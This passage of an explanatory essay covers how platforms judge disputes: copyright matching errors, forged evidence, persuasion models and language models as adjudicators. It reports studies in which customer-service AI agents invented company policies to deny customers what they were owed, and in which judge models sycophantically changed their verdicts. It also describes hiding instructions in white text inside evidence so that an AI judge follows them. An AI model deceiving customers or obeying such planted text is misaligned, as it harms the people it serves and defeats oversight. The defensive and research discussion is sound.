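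The second sample tested the opposite error. It contained 790 recordings of classical pieces whose copyright had expired. The performers had released the recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, but the system still claimed 359 of them (45.4%).

Some of those videos received more than one claim, making 417 claims in all. Content ID identified the right composition in 92.6% of them, but the wrong recording in every one. For example, it might mistake a 1960s performance of a Bach suite for another artist's recording from 2010.

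Other mistakes came from information claimants had entered in the database. One claimant appeared in 81 of the 417 claims, and the records behind its claims listed Bartók as the composer of a piece by Haydn. Haydn died in 1809 and Bartók in 1945, so the error can affect whether the copyright appears to have expired. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with deliberate false claims. Very careless record-keeping could look much the same from outside. YouTube doesn't require rightsholders to enter the date a copyright ends, so an old claim can continue until an uploader disputes it.

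The third sample covered 630 twentieth-century compositions. All were still protected in the EU, but only some were still protected in the United States. Shostakovich's First Symphony, for instance, is free to use in the US, but his Fifth isn't. Content ID can limit a claim to certain countries, so a perfect system would have claimed the First Symphony only in Europe. Of the claims on works still protected in the US, 62.0% applied there, compared with 49.1% of the claims on works not protected there.

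The likelihood ratio is 62.0 divided by 49.1, or about 1.26. If a work had an even chance of being protected in the US, learning that a claim covered the US would raise that chance to only 56%. Among works by the same composer, the gap between the two rates was smaller, at 6 to 9 percentage points.

Classical music is a hard test because hundreds of people record the same piece. For a current hit, a match is much stronger evidence of who should get the money. The 45.4% measures how often Content ID claims music that it should leave alone. The earlier calculation of Content ID's error rate needs a different number, the share of all claims that are wrong. Free classical recordings are presumably a small part of what people upload.

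The study didn't cover licences bought by uploaders. Karl Rock, a video maker, paid the music service Epidemic Sound for a track and used it in a video. Somebody else had downloaded the same track, slowed it down slightly and registered it as their own with a music distributor. They then claimed Rock's video on Facebook and took its revenue. The two tracks did match, but the claimant owned neither and Rock had a licence. Schneier (2022), in *$23 Million YouTube Royalties Scam*, describes a larger fraud, in which scammers convinced YouTube that other people's music was theirs and collected $23 million before they were caught.

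Arnórsson and colleagues also left out fair use. A matching system can measure how many seconds of a song a video contains, which is relevant, but US courts also consider how the video uses the song and whether it harms the market for the original. The system would produce the same match for a review that plays 20 seconds to explain why the chorus fails and an advertisement that plays the same 20 seconds as background music, though the advertiser probably needs a licence and the reviewer may not.

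### Forged and AI-made evidence

In 2025, an Airbnb host accused a London academic of causing more than £12,000 of damage to an apartment. The host sent pictures of a cracked coffee table and also complained about a stained mattress, a sofa, a television and other items. According to the AI Incident Database, Airbnb first sided with the host and asked the guest for £5,314, saying it had reviewed the pictures carefully. The guest had noticed that the damage differed between two pictures of the table.

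Airbnb reversed its decision after the guest contacted a newspaper, according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025). The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025) reports that Airbnb apologised, refunded her almost £4,300 and began an internal review. Airbnb warned the host that it would remove them if it received another similar report, according to Fox Business' *Airbnb apologizes after 'superhost' allegedly used AI-doctored photos to claim $16K*.

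The guest believed that AI had made or altered the pictures. Whether it was AI or older editing software hardly matters to the adjudicator, because the contradiction was visible in the host's own evidence. Asking for another angle or a short video takes little effort and can expose the same kind of contradiction, since a forger has to produce a second fake that agrees with the first.

Buyers can also use AI-generated images to get refunds from sellers dishonestly. *Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds* (Schneier, 2025) points to reports from China of scammers doing this.

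When documents are easy to forge, genuine ones also become weaker evidence. Suppose true owners can produce a certain document 70% of the time and false claimants 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 70 divided by 5, or 14. If forgery becomes so easy that half of false claimants produce the document, the ratio falls to 1.4. The table assumes even odds that the claimant is the owner, and all its figures are invented.

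| | True owners | False claimants | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the claimant is the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery is hard, document produced | 70% | 5% | 14 | 93% |
| Forgery is hard, no document | 30% | 95% | 0.32 | 24% |
| Forgery is easy, document produced | 70% | 50% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Forgery is easy, no document | 30% | 50% | 0.6 | 38% |

When forgery is easy, the absence of a document also tells the adjudicator less.

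Software that detects forgeries can reverse some of the loss. Suppose it flags 80% of forged documents and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If every document from a false claimant is a forgery, then 66.5% of true owners and 10% of false claimants produce a document that passes, and the ratio recovers to about 6.7.

A flag is harder to use. If 900 of 1,000 claimants are true owners, they submit 630 genuine documents, and the detector wrongly flags about 32. The 100 false claimants submit 50 forgeries, and it flags 40. So about 44% of the flagged documents are genuine, and a platform that banned everyone with a flagged document would ban many honest people. It should respond to a flag by asking for other evidence.

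Fake-image detectors tend to be less accurate on cropped or compressed images and on images from new generators, so a detector that scores well on clean test images may do worse on images sent through a messaging app. A forger may also be able to test fakes on the same detector until one passes. A platform should measure a detector's accuracy on the kind of files it receives, and keep measuring as generators change.

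It is often better to get the record behind a screenshot or delivery photograph than to rely on the picture. A courier's tracking data, for example, is harder for a seller to alter than a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep. Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* advises renters to take timestamped photographs when they arrive and leave, if necessary with an app that adds the date, but a date printed on a picture is easy to fake. Its advice to report any damage on arrival and keep the messages offers better protection, because the guest can't change the date on a message sent through the rental platform.

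### What a signed record can show

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record to the picture and signs that record with a secret key. If somebody later changes the picture without adding a valid new entry, the signature no longer matches.

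An adjudicator who checks the signature can learn which device or program signed the file and what edits are on record. A trusted timestamp can also show that the file existed by a certain time. Some AI image generators sign their output as AI-made, so the check would expose a host who submitted a generated image and forgot to remove the record.

The signature can't show that the scene was real. Somebody could point a signing camera at a printed fake, and a host could crack a table with a hammer and take an authentic photograph of the damage. The signature also doesn't establish ownership, because a camera can't determine who its user works for. A missing record is very weak evidence at present, since many devices don't create one, and taking a screenshot or uploading the picture to a website can remove it. If a platform treated unsigned pictures as suspicious, it would mostly penalise people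 with older phones.

### Which fact to check

An adjudicator with thousands of cases waiting may have time to check only one thing in each. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models this problem as a speaker trying to persuade a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one, and there is no penalty for lying.

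A complaint that a baker used a photographer's picture without permission is justified only if the complainant took the picture and never licensed it to the baker. Suppose that of every 100 such complaints, 60 meet both conditions, 30 come from photographers who took the picture but did license it to the baker, and 10 come from people who didn't take the picture, though the baker had no licence. All 100 complainants say that both conditions hold.

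The platform wrongly accepts 30 complaints if it checks only who took the picture, and 10 if it checks only the licence. Choosing between the checks by tossing a coin gives an average of 20. The platform should therefore check the fact that false claimants lie about more often, which here is the licence, even though authorship may seem the more natural question.

No cleverer procedure could get below 10. Let μ be the chance of a wrong decision about each kind of claimant. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that

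μ(honest) + μ(licensed it) + μ(didn't take it) ≥ 1

under any rule that checks at most one fact. When an honest claimant states the case, the platform either rejects it, which is a mistake, or accepts it after at most one check. One of the two dishonest claimants can make the same statement and pass the same check. The best the platform can do is to let the mistakes fall on the rarest group.

The model uses a fixed mix of claimants, but the real mix will change. If people discover that a platform checks only licences, more of them will complain about pictures they didn't take. Once these claimants outnumber the photographers who forgot or concealed a licence, the platform should switch to checking authorship. Randomly checking authorship in some cases from the start would make the policy harder to exploit.

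When evidence varies in strength, letting the claimant choose which evidence is checked can reduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, each of two facts has a strength between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the listener should accept the request if the two strengths add up to at least 1. A listener who always checks the first fact and requires a strength of at least 1/2 gets a quarter of cases wrong. Letting the claimant choose which fact to show, but requiring at least 2/3, reduces that to a sixth. A platform could similarly let a musician choose between showing project files and showing an early contract, as long as it required stronger evidence than it would if it made the choice itself.

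Sometimes one fact is useless without another. Suppose a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. The judge does best to hear the lawyer's full account of both testimonies first and then pick a witness at random. If each witness could have given any of three equally likely versions, this rule leads to a wrong decision in one case in six, while the best rule without randomness is wrong in two cases in nine. For the same reason, a platform should make a claimant describe all the evidence before revealing which piece it will check.

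With two facts and the right procedure, the listener is wrong at most a third of the time, whatever the mix of speakers. This guarantee depends on checks always revealing the truth, and checking a forged contract would not. A platform should therefore favour facts it can check in its own logs or with an outsider, even if a document from the claimant would be more directly relevant.

The model also has only one speaker. In separate work from 2001, Glazer and Rubinstein studied a debate in which two parties each try to persuade a third. On a platform, the second party can tell the adjudicator where to look. Airbnb reviewed both pictures of the coffee table, but it was the guest who noticed that the damage didn't match.

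## Language models as judges between two parties

An adjudicator compares some photos, but most of what it reads is each party's argument for why the platform should believe them, and a chatbot may have written both arguments. Language models read these arguments quickly and cheaply, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that their verdicts also depend on how well each side argues, and sometimes on which side comes first.

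### What the model receives and returns

A platform that uses a language model to judge a dispute gives it a prompt. For the bakery account, the prompt would contain the impersonation rule, the baker's complaint, the account holder's answer and any evidence, such as a lease or a summary of the login records. It would end with a request for a verdict with reasons. Unless the platform gives the model tools for looking things up, the model can use only the prompt and what it learned in training.

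In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) built a system to assist human judges in disputes over car insurance and domain names. A language model first sorts the case file under fixed headings: the facts both sides accept, the points in dispute, each side's arguments and demands, and the relevant rules and earlier cases. In the most detailed version, a model then labels every argument as strong or weak, names the stronger party, and accepts or rejects each demand, giving a short reason each time.

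In one case, an Indian vehicle owner took out insurance on December 19, 2002 and reported a theft on December 23. The insurer said the theft had happened on December 18 and the owner had shown its inspector a different vehicle. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sided with the owner, as India's national consumer commission had. The commission relied on a police report that a court had accepted, and the model cited the report too.

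Some of the model's other reasons were poor. The owner said the inspector had seen the vehicle. The insurer denied this and nothing supported it, but the model labelled the statement strong because it was "reasonable". The insurer also admitted that its inspector had been negligent, which helped the owner, yet the model counted the admission as a strong argument for the insurer. A platform that checked only the verdict would have missed both mistakes.

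Models seem to be worse at writing sound reasons for a decision than at answering questions about the rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for the Polish chamber that hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part, which involved deciding a case and drafting the judgment. Their judgments cited the wrong legal provisions and contained illogical arguments. All three models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

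### How much a better advocate helps

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far a model's verdict depends on who argues the case. They used 15 appeal court decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. For each side of each case, each model wrote five arguments of up to 300 words from the facts alone and five more from the facts and a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, for a total of 300 arguments per model.

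The researchers then tested 20 judge configurations, some of which were the same model set to different amounts of reasoning. Each judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, and had to name the winner. Every judge got the same 1,200 prompts, for a total of 24,000 trials.

Chance decided which advocate argued which side. If a judge paid no attention to the quality of the advocacy, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define a judge's pairwise persuadability as the distance from that half:

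*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p*₂ is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25. It is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Population persuadability is the average over all pairs of advocates, weighted by the number of trials.

Population persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. Chance accounts for some of this, because the measure counts any departure from a 50% win rate as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that decided at random would score about 0.04.

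In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between about 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The table shows results for six of the judges, including results from two follow-up tests.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after an argument for the other side only |
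|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning* | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

*The follow-up tests used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a platform dispute, the party with the better chatbot could gain a similar advantage. The study had no human advocates, but a teenager writing an appeal without help in a second language would presumably do even worse against GPT-5.1.

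A low figure in the first column doesn't always indicate independent judgment. GPT-5-nano has the lowest figure, but reversing the order changed most of its verdicts, so it probably couldn't distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one. The larger commercial models also resisted one-sided arguments, which suggests that their verdicts were based on the case itself.

Suttle and Lillis told the advocates to be honest and faithful to the facts, and gave the judges those facts separately. The study therefore measures how susceptible the judges were to advocacy, not to factual lies. It also can't show how many verdicts were wrong, because the cases had no agreed right answer and a better argument sometimes ought to win. By contrast, whether the account holder helped to found the bakery does have a right answer, which shouldn't depend on how well either side argues.

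### Which side comes first

Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the two sides in the opposite order. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some judges favoured one position. In 65% of trials, Mistral Small 3.2 chose the party it read second, while in 57%, DeepSeek's reasoning model chose the party it read first. A platform therefore can't solve the problem by always putting the respondent last.

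Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, since a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. With no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time when set to reason more, so two identical runs would differ in at most 6% of cases. Its verdicts changed with the order in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, when set to reason less, gave its usual answer only 89% of the time, so two identical runs would differ in at least 11% of cases, the same share that changed with the order. Order therefore probably affects Claude's verdicts, while Gemini's changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

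Hearing only one side is riskier. To test this, the researchers first asked each judge to decide the case without arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite verdict. Most of the smaller or openly downloadable models changed their verdict at least 70% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less than 20%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when given the opposing argument in a new prompt, but 55% when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency, learned in training, to agree with the user. Letting the losing party argue with the model in the same conversation would risk the same problem, so a platform should instead give the model a new prompt containing both sides' statements.

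### Substance and style

A better advocate may win by raising a point the judge would otherwise have missed, which helps the judge, or by presenting the same points more attractively. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate these effects by having an advocate argue against itself and giving only one version the real lawyers' arguments. The informed version won between 51% and 68% of the time across all eight match-ups, but only the 68% result was statistically significant by itself. Substance therefore matters, but most of the gains were small.

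Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and picked the more persuasive one in each. They agreed on 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, and neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive. Because there were only two graduates and they disagreed so often, this is only weak evidence that the judge models respond to features that lawyers don't care about.

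Among the judges, Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer arguments, while all four Qwen configurations favoured the side that made more. A ban seller who files hundreds of complaints could discover such a preference by trial and error, but someone appealing for the first time couldn't.

### Detecting lies from the text

People are bad at telling lies from truth. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of the research found an average accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for chance. If an adjudicator is right 54% of the time about both lies and truths, their impression that a claimant is sincere has a likelihood ratio of 54/46, or about 1.17. That would raise the probability that a complaint is true from 76% to only 79%.

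Software can't be relied on to do better once liars adapt. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a language model rewrote statements to fool an automated lie detector. People made lies pass as truthful 52.7% of the time, and the language model 90.6%. People also made truthful statements look deceptive 52.2% of the time, so an honest person's choice of words could count against them.

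The same work cites earlier research in which language models showed a stronger truth bias, or tendency to believe what they read, than people did. This bias can look like skill when most complaints are true. In the earlier example of 10,000 complaints, an adjudicator that believed every claimant would be right 94% of the time but would catch none of the untrue complaints.

A bias towards "lie" instead harms honest claimants. Suppose all 600 untrue complaints in that example are lies, and a detector flags 70% of them but also 30% of the true ones. At these invented rates, it would flag 420 liars and 2,820 honest claimants.

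Liars who write their own statements may reveal that they are lying. In an experiment reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false. They had a significant advantage when they argued for the truth, but language models did not. A liar who has a chatbot write the statement may therefore avoid this disadvantage.

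In a dispute with a company, an AI agent may write the company's side. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents in disputes over refunds, deposits and similar matters. The researchers first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to deny it. Some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of dispute. In five of the eight kinds of dispute, the most common method was to invent a company policy. An adjudicator can catch this by reading the real policy.

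Tone, fluency and apparent sincerity should therefore get almost no weight. Counting them would also penalise honest people who write badly.

### When one side argues for a falsehood

An opponent can point out a lie that the judge would have missed. Researchers have tested this through debate, which they hope will help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. One debater usually has to defend a false answer, as a lying party does in a disputed complaint.

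*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when nobody had hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Disputes on a platform are closer to Khan's experiment, since the parties know things that the adjudicator doesn't. But a party to a complaint can forge a text, whereas Khan's debaters drew on a genuine one.

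Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technical subjects. They chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single advocate argued for one answer, which was false half the time, their accuracy didn't improve.

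Debate helped model judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse when it was given only one advocate's arguments, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

A model's instructions can also affect its judgment more than the debate does. When the researchers wrote a false belief about the subject into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, the model was right only 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. A platform should therefore be careful about telling a model that most complaints of a certain kind are true, because the model might hold on to that belief even after a respondent has given good evidence against the complaint.

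Language models tend to side with whoever tells the story even when answers are easy to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming or logic problems and defended its solution to a weaker judge. Without an opponent, judges accepted too many wrong solutions. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree cut these false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings. The three included Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge.

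In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pairing. This suggests that one good reply from the respondent provides most of the benefit, as long as the adjudicator checks what it says. Checking is harder on a platform, because a judge can work through a program to see whether it fails but has no similar way to test a claim about the founding of a bakery.

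Rhetorical tricks can sway judges even when an opponent is there to respond. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The facts of each story stayed the same, but in most debates one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated reminders of its opening points. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary arguments, because the researchers kept only tricks that had already changed the verdict of at least one model.

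### Reluctance to say that the evidence conflicts

Models often pick a side when they should answer that they can't tell who is right. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models factual claims with evidence that other people had collected and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or not enough information. One claim was that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence indicated that they don't in healthy people, but it included a caution for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. A panel of three models answered "refuted" with 96% confidence.

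The table shows how often four models answered "supported" or "refuted" for the 150 claims that the dataset labelled as having conflicting evidence. The detailed instructions explained when to answer "conflicting", gave three examples and told the model not to force a choice. In the last column, the model had the same instructions but first listed the evidence for and against the claim.

| Model | Detailed instructions | Names of the verdicts with brief definitions | Detailed instructions, after listing the evidence |
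|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

Models also chose a side when there was too little evidence. With detailed instructions, they did so on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims labelled in the dataset as lacking evidence. In a second dataset, which Xu built partly by joining contradictory sources, the rate was 38% to 48% when evidence was missing.

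When two of the four language models Xu tested chose a side, they had often detected material support for the other side too. Xu used a new prompt to ask whether the evidence materially supported both sides, and required exact quotations. GPT-5.6 Terra found support for both in 29 of the 44 cases in which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's test of whether this method worked for them.

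The wording of the instructions makes a large difference. GPT-5.6 Terra did just as well without the three examples, as long as the instructions still defined "conflicting" and told it not to force a choice. The stricter wording may also have produced more false "conflicting" verdicts, but the paper contradicts itself on this.

Listing the evidence first helped three of the four models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. But part of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from answering "conflicting" more often overall. It gave that verdict on 20% of the claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%.

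The labels are uncertain. Two reviewers checked 20 claims, and there were none that both thought should be labeled "conflicting". The exact rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that wording has a large effect. The evidence also came from researchers rather than parties with a reason to lie, so these figures don't show how models handle two dishonest stories.

### Instructions hidden in a statement

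A party can put instructions to the model in its evidence. The account holder might attach a lease that includes, in white text, an instruction to reject the complaint. A person looking at the page wouldn't see the instruction, but software that extracts the text would pass it on to the model. The model receives the platform's rules and the parties' statements as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction from a party.

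A platform can clearly mark each party's text as evidence and tell the model never to follow instructions in it. This helps, but the model may still follow them. Limiting what a successful trick can achieve is safer. For example, the model that reads the parties' documents shouldn't be able to delete an account by itself. One model can extract the relevant facts from the lease into a fixed form, such as names, dates and an address, and another can decide the case from the form alone. The platform can also compare the text extracted from a document with what a person would see on the page, and run the case again without any passage that looks like an instruction.

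Neither a forged document nor a hidden instruction settles the dispute, because the party who sent it may still own the account. A designer or an assistant might also have added the hidden instruction without the party's knowledge.

### What the remedies achieve

The easiest precaution is to run every case twice, once with the claimant's account first and once with the respondent's first. If the verdicts differ, the platform can ask for more evidence or pass the case to a person. Suttle and Lillis found that switching the order changed 11% to 18% of verdicts from the large commercial models they tested. Their cases were unusually close, so a platform could expect fewer changed verdicts among ordinary complaints.

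A platform can also average the two results. If a model gives the claimant a 70% chance of being right in one order and 40% in the other, the average is 55%. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *TrustJudge*, using models that compared chatbot answers. They looked for contradictions, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. When the older model Llama-3.1-70B treated any disagreement between the two orders as a tie, contradictions appeared in 15.2% of the sets of answers. Adding up the probabilities from both orders reduced that to 4.4%.

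The probability a model gives its verdict word is a poor measure of its confidence if the model writes out its reasons first. Xu found that by the time gpt-oss-120b reached the verdict, it gave its chosen word a probability of almost exactly 100%, even in cases where it had wrongly taken a side. For such models, running the case several times and counting the verdicts is more informative. Neither method helps if the same fluent lie misleads the model whichever party's account comes first.

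One model could rewrite both parties' statements in neutral, plain language, at a similar length and under the same headings, before another model decides. This should remove some of the advantage of style. There is little direct evidence of how much it improves verdicts, and the rewriting can introduce errors. Pawar and colleagues found that a summary by one model could omit important information and occasionally invent some, so they merged summaries from three models. Even then, their example listed the insurer's disputed story about the theft under "Facts Agreed by Both Parties". The parties should be able to read and correct the rewritten statements.

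A platform can also make the model decide each fact separately. In the photographer's complaint, it would decide who took the picture and whether the baker had a licence. Xu tested a version in which a model split each claim into parts and a fixed rule combined the findings. This method did badly as a replacement for the overall verdict, because the rule couldn't account for which parts mattered most. It worked better as a check that could block a verdict for one side.

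The next table compares that check with other ways of stopping an unjustified verdict. Every row uses a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, except the last, which uses the fact-by-fact rule instead.

| Method | Took a side when the evidence conflicted | Correct when the evidence pointed one way |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 19% | 78% |
| Any vote for "conflicting" blocks a verdict for one side | 10% | 67% |
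| Average confidence must be at least 90% | 11% | 65% |
| Fact-by-fact check can block a verdict for one side | 10% | 65% |
| Fact-by-fact check, plus average confidence of at least 85% | 9% | 64% |
| Fact-by-fact rule decides alone | 10% | 39% |

The four methods between the first and last rows roughly halve the unjustified verdicts, but they lose 11 to 14 correct verdicts in every 100 cases with clear evidence. That loss is reasonable if the blocked cases go to a person who decides them well, but not if "conflicting" means that the post stays up without further review.

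Confidence is a weak guide to whether a verdict is correct, because the panel's average confidence was 90% for unjustified verdicts and 93% for correct ones. Dissent is useful, though, because in 13 of the 27 unjustified verdicts where all three votes were available, one model had voted for neither side and the other two had outvoted it.

Making models discuss a case until they agree can reduce their accuracy. Carro and colleagues found that when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In mixed panels of seven models, discussion without forced consensus raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A platform that uses a panel should therefore choose different models, let them vote independently and review the case again if any of them dissents.

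If an adjudicator had to quote a source for each fact it relies on, ordinary software could catch some fabrications. In the tests of customer-service agents, a false claim counted only if the judge model quoted the agent's exact words and a program found them in the transcript. A matching quotation shows only that somebody wrote the words, so the adjudicator should also record whether the source is a party's own statement or independent evidence, such as a login record. If the only support for "the holder co-founded the bakery" is the holder's own message, the adjudicator should say so in the finding.

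All these measurements are specific to the models and set-ups tested. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same instructions and claims, and the verdicts differed on 22% of the claims. A platform that changes its model, the wording of its instructions or even its hosting service needs to run its tests again.

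## Combining many reports about the same target

In the bakery dispute, only one person complained. A popular post or account can attract hundreds of reports, and the platform then has to decide how much their number should count. Two hundred reports of a scam are strong evidence if they come from strangers who each noticed it separately, but if they all come from someone who gets accounts banned for money, they show only that somebody paid to have the target banned.

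### Counting reports

The simplest rule is to hide a post once enough people have reported it. *Mass flagging abuse*, a staff post from the games company Blizzard, explains that the company's forum works this way and that moderators then review the hidden post. The forum treats each game character as a separate account, so one player can report the same post several times. Moderators can see this and suspend the player, but the post may already be hidden by then.

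Suppose a platform hides every post that receives 20 reports. A harmless joke with 200,000 viewers disappears if one viewer in 10,000 misunderstands and reports it. A scam with 100 viewers stays up even if 15 of them report it. Anyone who controls 20 accounts can hide any post.

Raising the threshold to 200 doesn't help much. At the same reporting rate, more than 1,300 people would have to see the scam before it disappeared, while an attacker would only need more accounts, which the reporting software Kayser-Bril described makes easy to use. Counting reports therefore lets whoever controls the most accounts decide the outcome.

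### Weighting reporters by accuracy

A better rule gives more weight to people who report accurately. A reporter's true-positive rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that they report, out of those they see. Their false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that they report. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a report from that person, and the weight is its logarithm:

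weight = log(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the platform can simply add up the weights if the reports are independent.

Suppose a user reports 30% of the rule-breaking posts they see and 10% of the acceptable ones, so they are three times as likely to report a post if it breaks the rules. If one post in ten breaks the rules, then out of every 100 posts they see, they will correctly report 3 and wrongly report 9. Three-quarters of their reports are wrong, but each one still raises the chance that the post breaks the rules from 10% to 25%. A platform that looked only at the share of reports it upheld might ignore this user and lose useful evidence.

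Ten independent reports of this kind have a combined ratio of 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, which makes it almost certain that the post breaks the rules. But if the ten reports are copies of one decision, the ratio is still 3 to 1 and the probability is still 25%. They are copies if one person sent them all, or if ten people reported the post at a friend's request without reading it.

Most groups of reports fall somewhere in between. A standard formula estimates how many independent reports *n* partly dependent ones are worth:

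effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ).

Here ρ is the average correlation between the reporters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to language models that compared pairs of answers. The errors of their ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

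The next table uses the effective number of reports instead of the actual number, and assumes each report has a ratio of 3. This is a rough approximation, because the formula describes the uncertainty of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority is right.

| Correlation between errors | Combined ratio of 10 reports | Combined ratio of 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,049 | a 48-digit number |
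| 0.05 | about 1,950 | about 104 million |
| 0.2 | about 51 | about 197 |
| 0.5 | about 7 | about 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

If the correlation between reports is 0.5, another 90 reports add almost nothing. At the same correlation, a platform that assumes the reports are independent will overstate the evidence from ten of them by a factor of about 8,000. Estimating the correlation is therefore more important than getting the count right.

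People who saw a post and didn't report it provide evidence too. In the example, they stay silent about 70% of rule-breaking posts and 90% of acceptable ones, so each silent viewer contributes a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If 50 such people saw the post and ten reported it, the combined ratio falls from 59,049 to about 2.5. It falls that far because 15 of the 50 would typically report a rule-breaking post and 5 would report an acceptable one, and ten is halfway between. Counting silent viewers would also protect the harmless joke with 200,000 viewers.

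### Learning accuracy without known answers

To calculate the weights, a platform needs to know which past reports were right, but it can't investigate them all. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a way to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed the method to handle errors in patient records, but it works for any group of people who judge the same items.

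The method starts by guessing the right answer for each item, for example by majority vote. It then works out how often each person disagrees with those guesses, gives more weight to people who disagree less often, and guesses the answers again. These steps repeat until the estimates stop changing much. *DAiSEE* (2016) used the method to label video clips by how bored, confused, engaged or frustrated the people in them looked.

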